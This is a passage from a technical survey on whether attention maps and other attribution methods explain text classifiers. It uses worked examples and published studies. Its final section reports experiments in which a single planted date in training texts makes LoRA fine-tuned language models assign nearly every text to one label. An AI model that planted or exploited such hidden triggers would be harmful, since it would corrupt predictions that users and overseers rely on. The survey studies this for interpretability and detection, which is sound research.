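The token that is bright in the attention map supplies more than 99% of the margin, but deleting it or moving its attention weight to the other token hardly changes the prediction. The prediction changes substantially only when a foreign token replaces the bright one.

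An attention map does not show how informative each token is. A token may receive high attention because it is more reliable than the others, because it is more frequent, or, as in the theorem of Varre and colleagues, only because its initial value happened to be favorable. A single map looks the same in all three cases.

The task did not require the model to select the token it weights most heavily, because equal weights would also solve it. If only one of ten words were informative, selection would be useful, but the attention map could look the same.

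A single map also gives little information about new inputs, because it compares only words with the same label. But in a one-layer model without positional information, several maps together can predict how attention will behave on a mixed string. The CLS token has the same score in every input, so it can serve as a common reference. Suppose the maps of two inputs are as follows:

| Input | Weights of the words, in order | Weight of the CLS token |
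|---|---|---|
| tisk okkin bralo | 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.1 |
| dunt feshi lorim | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 |

In any input, "okkin" gets six times the weight of the CLS token, and "dunt" gets twice its weight. In "tisk dunt bralo", "dunt" would get 33% of the weight and the two original words 50%, so the label would stay the same if all the words' values were equally strong. In "okkin feshi lorim", "okkin" would get 67% and change the label. An analyst could work this out without running the model on either string, but not from heat maps that leave out the CLS token.

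### More heads and layers

With several heads, a bright token may determine only one head's output, as in the four-head example discussed with the swap test. Averaging those four maps would show four moderately bright words, which is more accurate. But if some heads affect the label more than others, the average is misleading too, because a head with very concentrated attention may have little effect on the label.

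A second layer causes a more basic problem, because its attention weights apply to positions whose vectors already contain information from other words. In an extreme case, the first layer replaces every position's vector with the average of all ten vectors. The second layer could then put all its weight on the position of "okkin" and still use all ten words equally. Adding an MLP after the attention layer also makes the map harder to interpret, because the output is no longer a sum of one contribution per word.

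### The debate over attention as explanation

Researchers began to dispute the meaning of attention maps in 2019, mostly using text classifiers with pre-transformer designs. These classifiers typically had a recurrent encoder, which reads the text word by word, followed by one layer of attention. When the encoder reads in both directions, the vector at each position can depend on the whole text.

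Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention explains a prediction, attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested the first expectation by comparing how words rank by attention and by gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, average agreement for classifiers with recurrent encoders was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset and label. For simple models that processed each word separately before averaging, it was between 0.65 and 0.81.

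Attention and gradients agree closely in the simple models partly because of how Jain and Wallace computed the gradients. They held the attention weights fixed, so in these models a word's gradient contains its attention weight as a factor. Removing words one at a time avoids this problem, and the results still agreed much better with attention in the simple models than in the recurrent ones. This fits the account above, in which a map is most trustworthy when each position contains only its own word.

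To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights of trained models. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the model's attention highlighted "waste". Moving the attention to other words, including "was", gave the same prediction. Jain and Wallace reasoned that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the output, so a heat map that highlighted either was misleading.

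In a single-token-sufficient task, such alternative weights exist for every input. The table above shows that swapping the weights of two tokens lowers the probability of the correct label by only about three percentage points, even though one token supplied almost all of the original margin. The model could have reached the same answer from another token, but this doesn't mean that it did. The film review is less clear because a recurrent encoder may have copied evidence from "waste" into the vector at "was".

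Jain and Wallace also found an exception that fits this interpretation. In hospital records of patients with diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the predictions a lot. They suggested that a few words in these records indicate the disease very precisely, so a model loses its evidence when it attends to other words. They acknowledged that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, but held that a model should then highlight all of them. A polarized classifier fails this standard even when its map correctly identifies the word it uses.

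Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with other importance measures but objected to the alternative weights. One objection was that choosing new weights by hand, separately for each input, does not show that any trained model would produce them, because a trained model computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. They also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only possible one. Film reviews in their data average 179 tokens, which a two-label classifier reduces to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings give the same result.

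In their own, stricter test, they trained a second model to match the original's predictions while using different attention. On film reviews, the second model had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses) of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, even though its attention differed considerably. The alternative attention patterns were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace found. In a single-token-sufficient task, if chance decides which word comes to dominate, retraining with a new random seed should be enough to produce a model with similar predictions but different attention.

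Wiegreffe and Pinter also used trained attention weights to guide a simpler network that processed each word separately. On film reviews, this network had an F1 score of 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an adversarially trained model. They concluded that the original weights captured real information about which words matter. The test would not work on a task where any single token reveals the label, because the network could classify almost perfectly with any of these weights.

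### Erasing attention weights

Serrano and Smith removed items one by one until the predicted label changed, either in order of attention weight or in order of the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. In ten of the 16 models with encoders, the label changed after fewer removals in gradient order than in attention order for more than half of the test documents. Many documents kept their predicted label until most of the items were gone, even in models that attended over hundreds of words.

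Serrano and Smith concluded from late changes of this kind that, in many of their cases, the highest-weighted items were not the reason for the decision. But when any single token reveals the label, even a classifier that uses only its top word would keep its label until no words were left. The number of removals therefore depends on how much spare evidence the input contains, as well as on how the model uses it.

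Serrano and Smith's documents contained mixed evidence, and their encoders provide another explanation. In models without an encoder, removing far fewer items changed the label, and attention identified which items to remove about as well as the gradient did, or better. Ranking items by the product of the two often worked better still. This makes sense for a one-layer model, where the gradient for an attention weight reflects the token's value, and weight times value is the token's contribution.

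### Later replies

Later researchers tried to improve attention maps as well as criticise them. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several proposals, such as training attention to be sparse or accounting for the length of the value vectors. It also mentions the question of why anyone should rely on attention when other attribution methods exist. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), some researchers were arguing by 2022 that how useful attention is as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

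Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, come closest to addressing interchangeable tokens. They describe text classification as a possible case of causal overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough for the effect. For example, high attention to any one of several passages in a film review would be enough for a favourable classification. They think this may be harmless, but generally prefer explanations in which different attention weights lead to different outputs.

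Naim and Asher's solution is to remove the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the head's output. If all the tokens have identical value vectors, this makes their weights equal, whatever they were before. The equal weights correctly show that the choice among these tokens made no difference to this output, but they no longer show which token the model selected. Corrected weights can also be negative, so they don't always form a probability distribution, although Naim and Asher state that they do. For example, if three tokens have one-dimensional values of 1, 0 and −1 and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the corrected weights are about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15.

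### Why equal weights cost so little in text classification

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, proposed that the two sides of the debate had looked at different kinds of task. They trained models with all attention weights fixed at equal values and compared them with ordinary ones. The average relative loss in performance was 0.1% on tasks with a single text, such as classifying reviews. It was 49.5% on tasks with a pair of texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and 51.2% on translation. (The 0.1% seems too low. The accuracies they list imply a relative loss of about 0.6%, which is still tiny.)

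Attention weights can affect a classifier's output even if they do not reflect its reasoning. Some researchers argue that they do not reflect it, because attention over a single text is only a gate that scales each position up or down. But a gate that lets only one word through still determines the prediction.

Redundancy among tokens suggests a different interpretation, which Vashishth and colleagues did not test. If many words indicate the same label, a model trained with equal attention weights can learn to use all of them and do as well as one that learns its weights. Its success shows that the task did not require selecting particular words. Attention may still affect the predictions of a model that learned its weights, since that model may have come to depend on a few words.

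Vashishth and colleagues also found support for this interpretation when they imposed equal weights on models already trained with ordinary attention. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.9 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 when the weights were equal from the start. On film and Yelp reviews, it fell by 6.3 to 8.0 points. The trained models therefore did depend on their weights. In a purely redundant task, even this test could fail to detect the dependence, because equal weights would leave the prediction unchanged, as in the table above.

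The other result helps separate the effect of redundancy among words from that of recurrent encoders mixing information between them. Wiegreffe and Pinter's simpler network had no such encoder. Using equal weights instead of learned ones lowered its F1 score only from 0.817 to 0.812 on short film-review sentences and from 0.888 to 0.863 on full reviews. On the diabetes records, which average 1,858 tokens and contain few relevant words, the score fell from 0.699 to 0.404. So even without an encoder that mixes the words, equal weights lower the score much more when evidence is rare than when it is widespread.

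The models' design partly explains the large losses on pairs of texts. In the simpler of the two designs that Vashishth and colleagues tested, the classifier receives a weighted average of one text, and the other text can affect the answer only through the weights. Making the weights equal therefore removes the other text's influence. On a standard three-label dataset of sentence pairs, this lowered accuracy from 75.7% to 33.9%, about the level of guessing. The drop shows that the model needed information from both texts, but not that it had to give more weight to particular words. Translation provides better evidence that the model needs to select words, because equal weights there still pass on information from the source text but prevent the model from giving more weight to the words it needs at each step.

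### When the weights themselves encode the label

Attention can also highlight tokens that carry no information. In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021) trained a film-review classifier whose attention could select only from the first five words of the review and four default tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", which were the same in every input. But the model computed its attention from the whole review, so it could select a different default token for each label.

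| Model after the attention layer | Label | Attention to "A" | Attention to "B", "C" and "D" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | positive | 68.0% | 0.3% | 68.3% |
| Simple sum | negative | 0.1% | 93.4% | 93.5% |
| Recurrent convolutional network | positive | 16.1% | 0.9% | 17.0% |
| Recurrent convolutional network | negative | 1.3% | 83.9% | 85.2% |

These figures are averages over ten runs, measured on the training data. The pattern was strong in three of the four cases, but the recurrent convolutional network placed most of its attention for positive reviews on real words. Bai and colleagues call the pattern a combinatorial shortcut, because the combination of weights and tokens encodes the label. They suggest that the fixed word vectors determined the choice, since the vector for "A" was slightly closer to "good" than to "bad" and the other three were closer to "bad".

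In the model with a simple sum, "A" supplied much of the output for positive reviews, but its weight was high because of other words in the review. Correctly identifying the token that drives the output can therefore still mislead someone who wants to know which words justified the label.

A one-layer classifier with a CLS token has less scope for this, because each word's score is fixed. But if all the words for one label had low scores, the CLS token would get more weight in inputs with that label, and its value vector could then help indicate the label. An analyst can check for this by comparing the CLS token's average weight across labels.

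Bai and colleagues propose two corrections. One first trains the rest of the model with random attention weights, then freezes it and trains only the attention layer. The other gives some training examples more influence, so that the attention weights no longer predict the label. Under their assumptions, each example's influence should be the overall frequency of its label divided by the frequency of that label among examples with the same attention pattern. If half of all reviews are positive but 95% of those where attention highlights "A" are, a positive review with this pattern gets an influence of 0.53, and a negative one gets 10. They report that both corrections improved the explanations from a method that accounts for another model's predictions by selecting a fixed number of words.

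Neither correction is designed to balance interchangeable tokens. Random attention would give all the words useful value vectors, but in the value-softmax model, training the scores afterwards would still shift weight to the token with the largest value projection. Bai and colleagues define the ideal explanation as the selection of input that best predicts the label. In a single-token-sufficient task, any single word meets this definition, so there is no unique ideal map.

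### Predicting behaviour on unseen data

An attention pattern can help predict a model's behaviour on new inputs even if it doesn't cause that behaviour. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. The training labels fit two rules, so a model could check either whether the numbers of opening and closing parentheses were equal or whether the parentheses were properly nested. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary validation data. The researchers then tested them on strings such as "))((())(", which have as many opening as closing parentheses but are not properly nested.

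Using only strings like those in the training data, they looked for attention heads whose weights separated positions where the nesting had gone wrong from other positions. Models with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings. The same approach worked for 79 language models that learned to turn English statements into questions.

The heads did not always help implement the rule they predicted. When the researchers forced all heads in the parenthesis models to use equal weights, models with one type of nesting-related head became worse at following the nesting rule on the new strings, but models with another type became better. On ordinary data, the same change lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points on average. This agrees with the calculations above, which show that tests on ordinary inputs can miss a strong dependence on the attention weights.

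Some of the one-layer models trained without weight decay also relied on a single token, but only for unfamiliar strings, which they accepted if the first symbol was an opening parenthesis. They could not have used this rule on the training data, where it mislabels half of the negative examples. The first symbol is not a sufficient token in this task, so this isn't an example of polarization, but it shows that a model can rely on one token outside the training distribution even if it doesn't do so within it.

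These predictions came from comparing many models whose behaviour on the new strings was known. A single map alone would not have shown which pattern to look for. One could apply the same method to tasks where any single token reveals the label, by training many classifiers and testing whether attention concentration, measured on ordinary inputs, predicts the flip rate.

### Checks an analyst can make

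Retraining the classifier with several random seeds tests whether a token is bright only by chance. Wiegreffe and Pinter used eight seeds and found that attention stayed similar on short film-review sentences but varied widely on records of patients without diabetes. If the bright token changes from seed to seed and accuracy doesn't, the token was probably interchangeable with others. If the same token is bright every time, the cause probably isn't chance, but it could be the token's frequency rather than how informative it is.

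To test whether the bright token influences the prediction, the analyst can replace it with a word that indicates another label and measure how often the prediction changes. The analyst should also replace a dim token with the same word, since a high-scoring word attracts attention wherever it is placed. The difference between the two rates measures the effect of removing the bright token.

If a model trained with equal attention weights is as accurate as the ordinary model, the task does not require attending to some tokens more than others. The analyst can then run both models on the same strings with one foreign word in each. If only the ordinary model changes its answer, its learned attention has made it depend on a single token without improving its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

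## Do other attribution methods cope better with interchangeable tokens?

An attribution method gives each input token a number for its part in a prediction. Some methods use attention weights as these numbers, while others delete tokens, replace them or compute derivatives. Some of these other methods expose a dominant token, and whether they do depends mostly on what they put in place of a removed token.

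### One input, two classifiers

Suppose an input in a task with two labels contains ten different words that all indicate label 1. A polarized classifier gives one of them, "okkin", an attention weight of 0.91 and each of the other nine 0.01. The value projection of "okkin" is 6 and that of every other word is 3. The margin is therefore 5.73, and label 1 has a probability of 99.7%.

An averaging classifier has the same margin but gives each of its ten words a weight of 0.1 and a value projection of 5.73. Both classifiers give the CLS token no weight and have a margin of 0 on an input without words. The figures for both classifiers are calculations, not published results.

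### Deleting a word or replacing it

Leave-one-out is the most direct method. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) defines a word's importance as the drop in the probability of the model's original predicted label when the word is removed. Deleting "okkin" from the polarized classifier's input lowers the probability of label 1 from 99.7% to 95.3%, so the prediction doesn't change. Replacing "okkin" with a foreign word that has the same attention score but supports label 2 just as strongly lowers it to 0.6%.

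Deleting "okkin" doesn't change the predicted label, but replacing it with the foreign word does, as with the bright token in the earlier two-token example. Both results are correct, but the second depends on the foreign word's score and strength. If these only match those of the other nine words, label 1 still has a probability of 92%.

For a one-layer, one-head classifier, the effect of a deletion on the margin has a simple formula:

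$$m - m_{-i} = \frac{s_i\,(u_i - m)}{1 - s_i}$$

Here $m_{-i}$ is the margin without word i. The numerator is the expression that drives the attention scores during training. Leave-one-out therefore depends on a word's weight and on whether its value projection is above the weighted average. It gives 2.73 for "okkin" and −0.03 for each other word, so deleting any of the others slightly raises the margin. If all ten value projections were equal, leave-one-out would give zero for every word, even one with 91% of the attention.

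### Gradients

Gradients measure how the output responds to a tiny change in a token's embedding, and they can make important inputs appear irrelevant when those inputs are redundant. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes a network whose output stops rising once the sum of two inputs reaches 1. If both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 changes nothing, because the other is sufficient on its own. Both gradients are also zero, so both inputs appear irrelevant by either measure.

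Softmax attention has no such hard ceiling on the margin. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* derives the gradient for a one-layer classifier. With a single head, the gradient has one part from the value vector, proportional to $s_i$, and another from the attention score, proportional to $s_i(u_i - m)$. These factors are 0.91 and 0.25 for "okkin", and 0.01 and −0.03 for each other word, so the gradient clearly identifies "okkin". Using the probability instead of the margin multiplies every gradient by 0.003 but leaves their order unchanged.

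The paper concludes that gradients and similar methods are more informative than attention weights because they also reflect the value vectors and the final layer. In the polarized classifier, though, every word supports the right label, so the gradient adds little to the attention map.

Two common variants turn the gradient into a signed score for each word. Gradient times input takes the gradient's dot product with the word's embedding. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input to the real one, then takes the dot product with the difference between the two embeddings. The baseline is supposed to represent missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the embedding of a special mask token, which works because its model was trained to predict masked tokens at every position. Ordinary next-token models have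 no trained mask embedding, and a vector of zeros may be unlike anything they have processed.

The paper that derives the gradient also analyses LIME, a method that masks random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. In long texts, a word's LIME coefficient is roughly its weight times its value, minus the same product for the replacement token, up to a constant factor. A badly chosen replacement token can therefore hide a word's influence. The proof assumes that the exponentiated attention scores stay within fixed bounds as the text grows, which forces every weight towards zero. A head that keeps nearly all its weight on one word breaks this assumption, so the formula may be inaccurate for polarized classifiers.

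### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the standard formula. Let v(S) be the quantity to explain when only the tokens in set S are present, and let d be the number of tokens. Token i receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

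where N is the set of all tokens. This is the average change in v when token i joins, if the tokens arrive in random order.

Suppose v is 1 when the classifier predicts label 1 and 0 otherwise, and absent words are deleted. Every non-empty subset of the words gives the right label, so only the first word added changes v. Each of the ten words comes first in a tenth of all orders, so its Shapley value is 1/10. This is true for both the polarized and the averaging classifier. It would also be true for a classifier that needed all ten words, because then only the last word added would change v.

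*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this ambiguity with a simple rule-based model. The model gives a review a score of 0.7 if it contains "nice", and 0.6 if it contains "good" but not "nice". For a review with both words, the Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". A reader cannot tell from these values whether the model needs both words or one is redundant.

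The ten words no longer get equal credit when the quantity being explained, v, is continuous. If v is the probability of label 1, "okkin" gets 18% of the credit and each other word gets 9%. If v is the margin, "okkin" gets 55% and each other word gets 5%. The split is more even for the probability because any one word alone brings it close to its maximum.

Replacing absent words has a larger effect. If a matched foreign word replaces each absent word, the polarized classifier predicts label 1 exactly when "okkin" is present. The Shapley value for the predicted label is then 1 for "okkin" and 0 for every other word. In the averaging classifier, each word's value is still 1/10.

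Sarpong and Commey distinguish two ways to define absence that correspond to this contrast. A conditional value function averages the output over inputs that naturally occur with the known words. In a single-token-sufficient task, those inputs contain only words with the same label, so the words again get equal credit for the predicted label. An interventional value function draws the absent words independently of the known ones, which creates strings that mix words from different labels. Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions agree only if the features are independent, and here they are not, because one word determines the group of all the others.

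The table compares the methods on the same input and gives every result as an effect on the margin. The results for gradient times input and integrated gradients were calculated assuming a score of ln 91 (about 4.5) for "okkin", 0 for all other scores, and a vector of zeros as the baseline.

| Method | What it measures | "okkin" | Each other word | Each word, averaging classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
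| Leave-one-out | effect of deleting the word | 2.73 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | local effect of scaling the word's embedding | 6.57 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Integrated gradients | the word's part as all embeddings grow from zero | 4.26 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Shapley value, deletion | average effect of adding the word | 3.16 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Matched replacement | effect of a foreign word in its place | 10.92 | 0.06 | 1.15 |

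All five methods rank "okkin" first in the polarized classifier, but they differ greatly in how much credit they give the other words. The leave-one-out and Shapley rankings also depend on "okkin" having the largest value projection. If the value projections were equal and the weights unchanged, both methods would give all ten words equal credit, while matched replacement would still single out "okkin".

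### Input reduction and sufficient subsets

Input reduction repeatedly removes the least important word as long as the prediction stays the same. Feng and colleagues applied it to three tasks and found that one or two words were often enough. The reduced inputs averaged 2.3 words for questions about a text, 1.5 for sentence pairs (where they shortened only one of the two sentences) and 2.3 for questions about an image. In one case, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

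Feng and colleagues treat such results as a fault in the model, because people cannot answer the shortened questions. When any single token reveals the label, though, one remaining word is legitimate evidence, and the fact that only one remains doesn't reveal uneven reliance, for the same reason as in Serrano and Smith's removal test. Which word remains isn't conclusive either. If leave-one-out is the measure of importance, "okkin" remains in the polarized classifier, but a single word would also remain in a classifier with equal attention, namely the one with the largest value projection.

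A related method looks for several sufficient subsets of features instead of one. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018, *What made you do this?*) search for a small set of features that keeps the model's output above a chosen threshold when everything else is masked, then set those features aside and repeat the search on the rest. If the model's output is the maximum over several separate groups of features, and each group passes the threshold, the procedure finds all the groups.

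For the ten words, the number of sufficient subsets depends on the threshold. If masking means deletion and the threshold is a probability of 90%, both classifiers have ten sufficient subsets of one word each. At 99%, the averaging classifier still has ten, but the polarized classifier has only one, "okkin", because the other nine words together reach only 95.3%. A high threshold can therefore show that the polarized classifier has learned a stronger value for "okkin", but not that "okkin" gets more attention.

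In *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023) mask words in order of their integrated gradients until the label flips, and record the words that were left just before the flip. They then count how often the model gives the same label to texts containing those words in a second dataset from a different source. When they tested a sentiment classifier trained on tweets on Amazon reviews, it gave a negative prediction to 97.5% of the texts with "worst". This second step would help with interchangeable tokens. In a single-token-sufficient task, the second dataset could consist of mixed strings. The model would then assign a dominant word's label to most of the strings containing that word, but would not do so for a neglected word.

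### Planted shortcuts with a known answer

To find out which attribution methods work, researchers need a model whose important tokens they already know. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, created such models by planting artificial cues in three text collections: short film-review sentences (SST2), full film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments with toxicity labels. They used three types of cue:

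- **Single token.** One of two new tokens is present and determines the label.
- **Token in context.** The same tokens determine the label, but only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and their order determines the label.

They inserted the cues into copies of existing texts, set the labels to match and added these examples to the original data, which made each dataset 20% larger. They then trained two kinds of classifier, one based on BERT, a pretrained transformer, and one on an LSTM, a recurrent network.

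The classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate on test texts where only the cue predicted the label, which confirmed that they used the cues. Classifiers trained on the original data scored 50% on these texts, so nothing else in them could have revealed the label.

Bastings and colleagues scored each attribution method by its precision. For a cue of k tokens, this is the share of the k top-ranked tokens that belong to the cue. They also measured how far down the ranking the lowest-ranked cue token appeared. The table gives the precision on the full film reviews.

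| Method | BERT: single / context / pair | LSTM: single / context / pair |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.99 / 0.62 / 0.61 | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.79 |
| LIME, 3,000 masked copies | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 |

No method was best for both models. The length of the gradient worked very well for BERT on all three datasets, but for the LSTM it often found only one of the two tokens in a cue. Results also depended heavily on how a method was implemented. On the single-token cue in film reviews, integrated gradients for BERT had a precision of 0.99 with a mask token as the baseline and 0.59 with a vector of zeros. Averaging the components of the gradient instead of taking its length reduced precision for BERT to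 between 0.34 and 0.46. Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

The protocol works because only the planted cue predicts the label in its texts, so a model that classifies them correctly must have used the cue. When any of ten words is sufficient, a model could reach perfect accuracy using any of them, so the data don't determine a correct ranking. A method that gives all the credit to "okkin" would be right about the polarized classifier but wrong about the averaging one.

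Extending the protocol could answer this open question. One could plant two cues for each label and always insert them together during training. In test texts where the two cues indicate different labels, the model's prediction would show which cue it follows. One could then check whether an attribution method ranks that cue first in texts where both cues indicate the same label.

### Two numbers for each word

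Most attribution methods give each token a single number, and many treat the output as the sum of these numbers. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski et al., 2024) proves that softmax transformers are not additive in this way, except in trivial cases. The proof uses sequences that repeat one word. In an additive model, each copy of "tisk" adds the same amount to the output. Softmax attention averages the copies' identical value vectors, so one copy and five copies give the same result.

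The proof leaves out positional information but covers several layers. If a CLS token takes part of the weight, each extra copy of a word raises the margin by less than the one before, so the model is still not additive. Leemann and colleagues trained standard transformers on data whose labels came from an additive rule. When the input repeated the word "perfect", the models' outputs stayed almost constant, although the rule required a steady rise.

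As a remedy, they propose the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model (SLALOM), which gives each word a value and an importance. The predicted margin is the average of the values, weighted by the softmax of the importances. A one-layer, one-head attention classifier has the same form, with the value projection as the value and the attention score as the importance. A single score for "okkin" mixes the two, whereas SLALOM can show that the classifier has learned useful values for the other nine words but gives them little weight.

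Leemann and colleagues prove that 2V − 1 runs of the model are enough to recover both numbers for V words, if the model has exactly this form and is not constant. The example has ten words, so it needs 19 runs. Running the model on each word alone gives that word's value, which is 6 for "okkin" and 3 for the others. Running it on "okkin" and one other word gives a margin of 5.97, so "okkin" must have 99% of the weight in that pair.

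This calculation fails for two words with equal values, because their weighted average is the same whatever the weights are. Pairing each word with a foreign word works, because the foreign word's value is very different. So SLALOM also needs mixed strings to measure an imbalance between words that support their label equally strongly.

The paper proposes two fitting procedures. The faster one suits this purpose better because it uses random pairs of words from the vocabulary, many of which would combine different labels. The other deletes words from one input, which never creates a string with mixed labels in this task. It is designed to predict the effects of deletions, and its predictions had up to 70% less error than those of the closest competing method when up to ten words were missing.

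Leemann and colleagues also combine the two numbers into one score, the value times the exponentiated importance, which is proportional to a word's contribution to the output. They describe it as the gradient of the output as the word is gradually removed, but it omits a term that arises because the remaining weights must still add up to 1. The full gradient is the $s_i(u_i - m)$ from the leave-one-out formula. On a deletion test with film reviews, the combined score and an approximation of Shapley values tied for the best average result.

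### Benchmarks on larger models

Recent benchmarks mostly test whether a method can find one important passage or cue. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), hid a sentence with an invented password in a long, unrelated text and asked a language model with 7 billion parameters for the password. They measured the share of attribution that fell on the hidden sentence, the question and the general instructions. Even in short texts, the existing methods placed more than half of the attribution on irrelevant words. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, several methods were close to a uniform guess, and at 10,000 tokens the share on irrelevant words could exceed 90%.

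Part of this decline comes from the measure itself, because small errors on each irrelevant word add up as the text grows. A method could also get a perfect score by giving all the credit to the question and none to the password. The results are still a reason not to read small scores in long texts as signs of influence.

In a variant of the test that is closer to the problem of interchangeable tokens, Zhang and colleagues inserted three sentences with different passwords, and the model consistently answered with the first. If the passwords had been the same, the answer would not have shown which sentence the model used. When they increased the attention scores of the second sentence, the probability of its password rose from about 14% to 40%, and the answer changed. They used this finding to build an attribution method, which learns an adjustment to each token's attention scores that makes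 the answer more likely. The method scored 10 to 30% higher than the other methods on their tests.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compares attribution methods on a model with 8 billion parameters by masking the top-ranked tokens. It reports a disruption score, where lower is better, and a recovery score, where higher is better. Gradient times input scored 34 for disruption and 63 for recovery on questions where only one passage contains the answer. On film reviews it scored 83 and 84, so its ranking made almost no difference. This may be because many words in a review each reveal the sentiment, although a poor ranking could have the same effect.

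Comparing a prediction with the model's usual behaviour can also help. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tests classifiers that combine images with text and measures how much each prediction depends on the image and on the text. In medical data, text normally dominated in 72% of cases, but the image dominated in 78% after the researchers planted a hospital marker in the images. Their method flagged every case with a marker in the image and 74% of those with a cue in the text, without false alarms. The groups were small, with at most 15 inputs each, and the test again used a cue whose importance was known in advance.

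### Combining the tests

To reveal the imbalance, an analyst must measure both which words the classifier could use and which it does use. To find which it could use, the analyst can run the classifier on each word alone. If all ten words give the right label with high confidence, the classifier has learned to use any of them. To find which it does use, the analyst can replace each of the ten words in turn with a range of foreign words, as in the earlier test of one bright and one dim token.

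In the polarized classifier, many foreign words would flip the label if they replaced "okkin" but not if they replaced another word. To flip the label by replacing "okkin", a foreign word with a value projection of −6 needs a score only ln 4.5, or about 1.5, above those of the nine ordinary words. If it replaces one of those nine instead, it needs a score ln 95, or about 4.6, above theirs. The choice of which word to replace therefore affects the label only when the foreign word's score falls between these two thresholds. In the averaging classifier, replacing any of the ten words would give the same result.

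The analyst can make the same comparison with Shapley values, which give one number per word, by computing them for the predicted label twice, once with deletion and once with matched replacement. For "okkin", the value rises from 0.1 to 1, while in the averaging classifier it stays at 0.1 for every word. With ten words, each computation takes at most 1,024 runs, one for every subset of the words, but Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact values at about 20 features.

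Single-word inputs and replacements don't require access to the attention weights. They therefore also work on models with several heads and layers.

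## Does the imbalance appear in real text and in large models?

A single token can determine the label a large language model predicts, at least if the training texts contain a planted token that perfectly matches one label. It is less clear what happens when many tokens are equally informative, because most ordinary text isn't like this.

### Weak words that are strong together

In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) measured how much single tokens reveal about the label in ordinary datasets. They used conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the label that remains once we know a text contains the token. With two equally common labels, it ranges from 0 bits, when the token settles the label, to 1 bit, when the token reveals nothing. They considered only tokens that occurred in at least 50 texts. Most of these had high entropy, both in IMDB film reviews and in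 CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions.

Several weak words can together make the label nearly certain. If 70% of the reviews containing a word are positive, the word's entropy is 0.88 bits, close to the maximum. But if a review contains ten such words and each is independent evidence, the probability that it is positive is 99.98%. A classifier that relied on only one of the words would be wrong 30% of the time, so training penalises this reliance. Training doesn't penalise it in a single-token-sufficient task, because any one token reveals the label.

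Most studies therefore plant a sufficient token in real text, as in the planted-cue tests of attribution methods. The rest of the text usually reveals the label too, so the model could use either. But the planted token is more reliable than any other word and easier to use than the whole text, so a network without attention would probably favour it as well.

### A planted token in fine-tuned language models

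Mateos Salles and colleagues studied models fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adapts a pretrained model to a new task by training relatively few new weights. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin trained matrices to some of the weight matrices. The rank is the number of columns in the first thin matrix and rows in the second. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, LoRA trains about 3% as many numbers as the full matrix contains at rank 64, and 0.05% at rank 1.

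They fine-tuned models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters from the Snowflake Arctic, OpenELM and Llama 3 families. Besides IMDB and CommonsenseQA, they used financial texts and short biographies labelled by occupation. In one experiment, they added a single date at a random position in every training text that had one particular label. At test time, every text contained the date, whatever its correct label. The table shows how many texts the models assigned to each label.

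| Fine-tuning data | Predicted label 0 | Predicted label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No planted date | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Date planted in texts with label 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Date planted in texts with label 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

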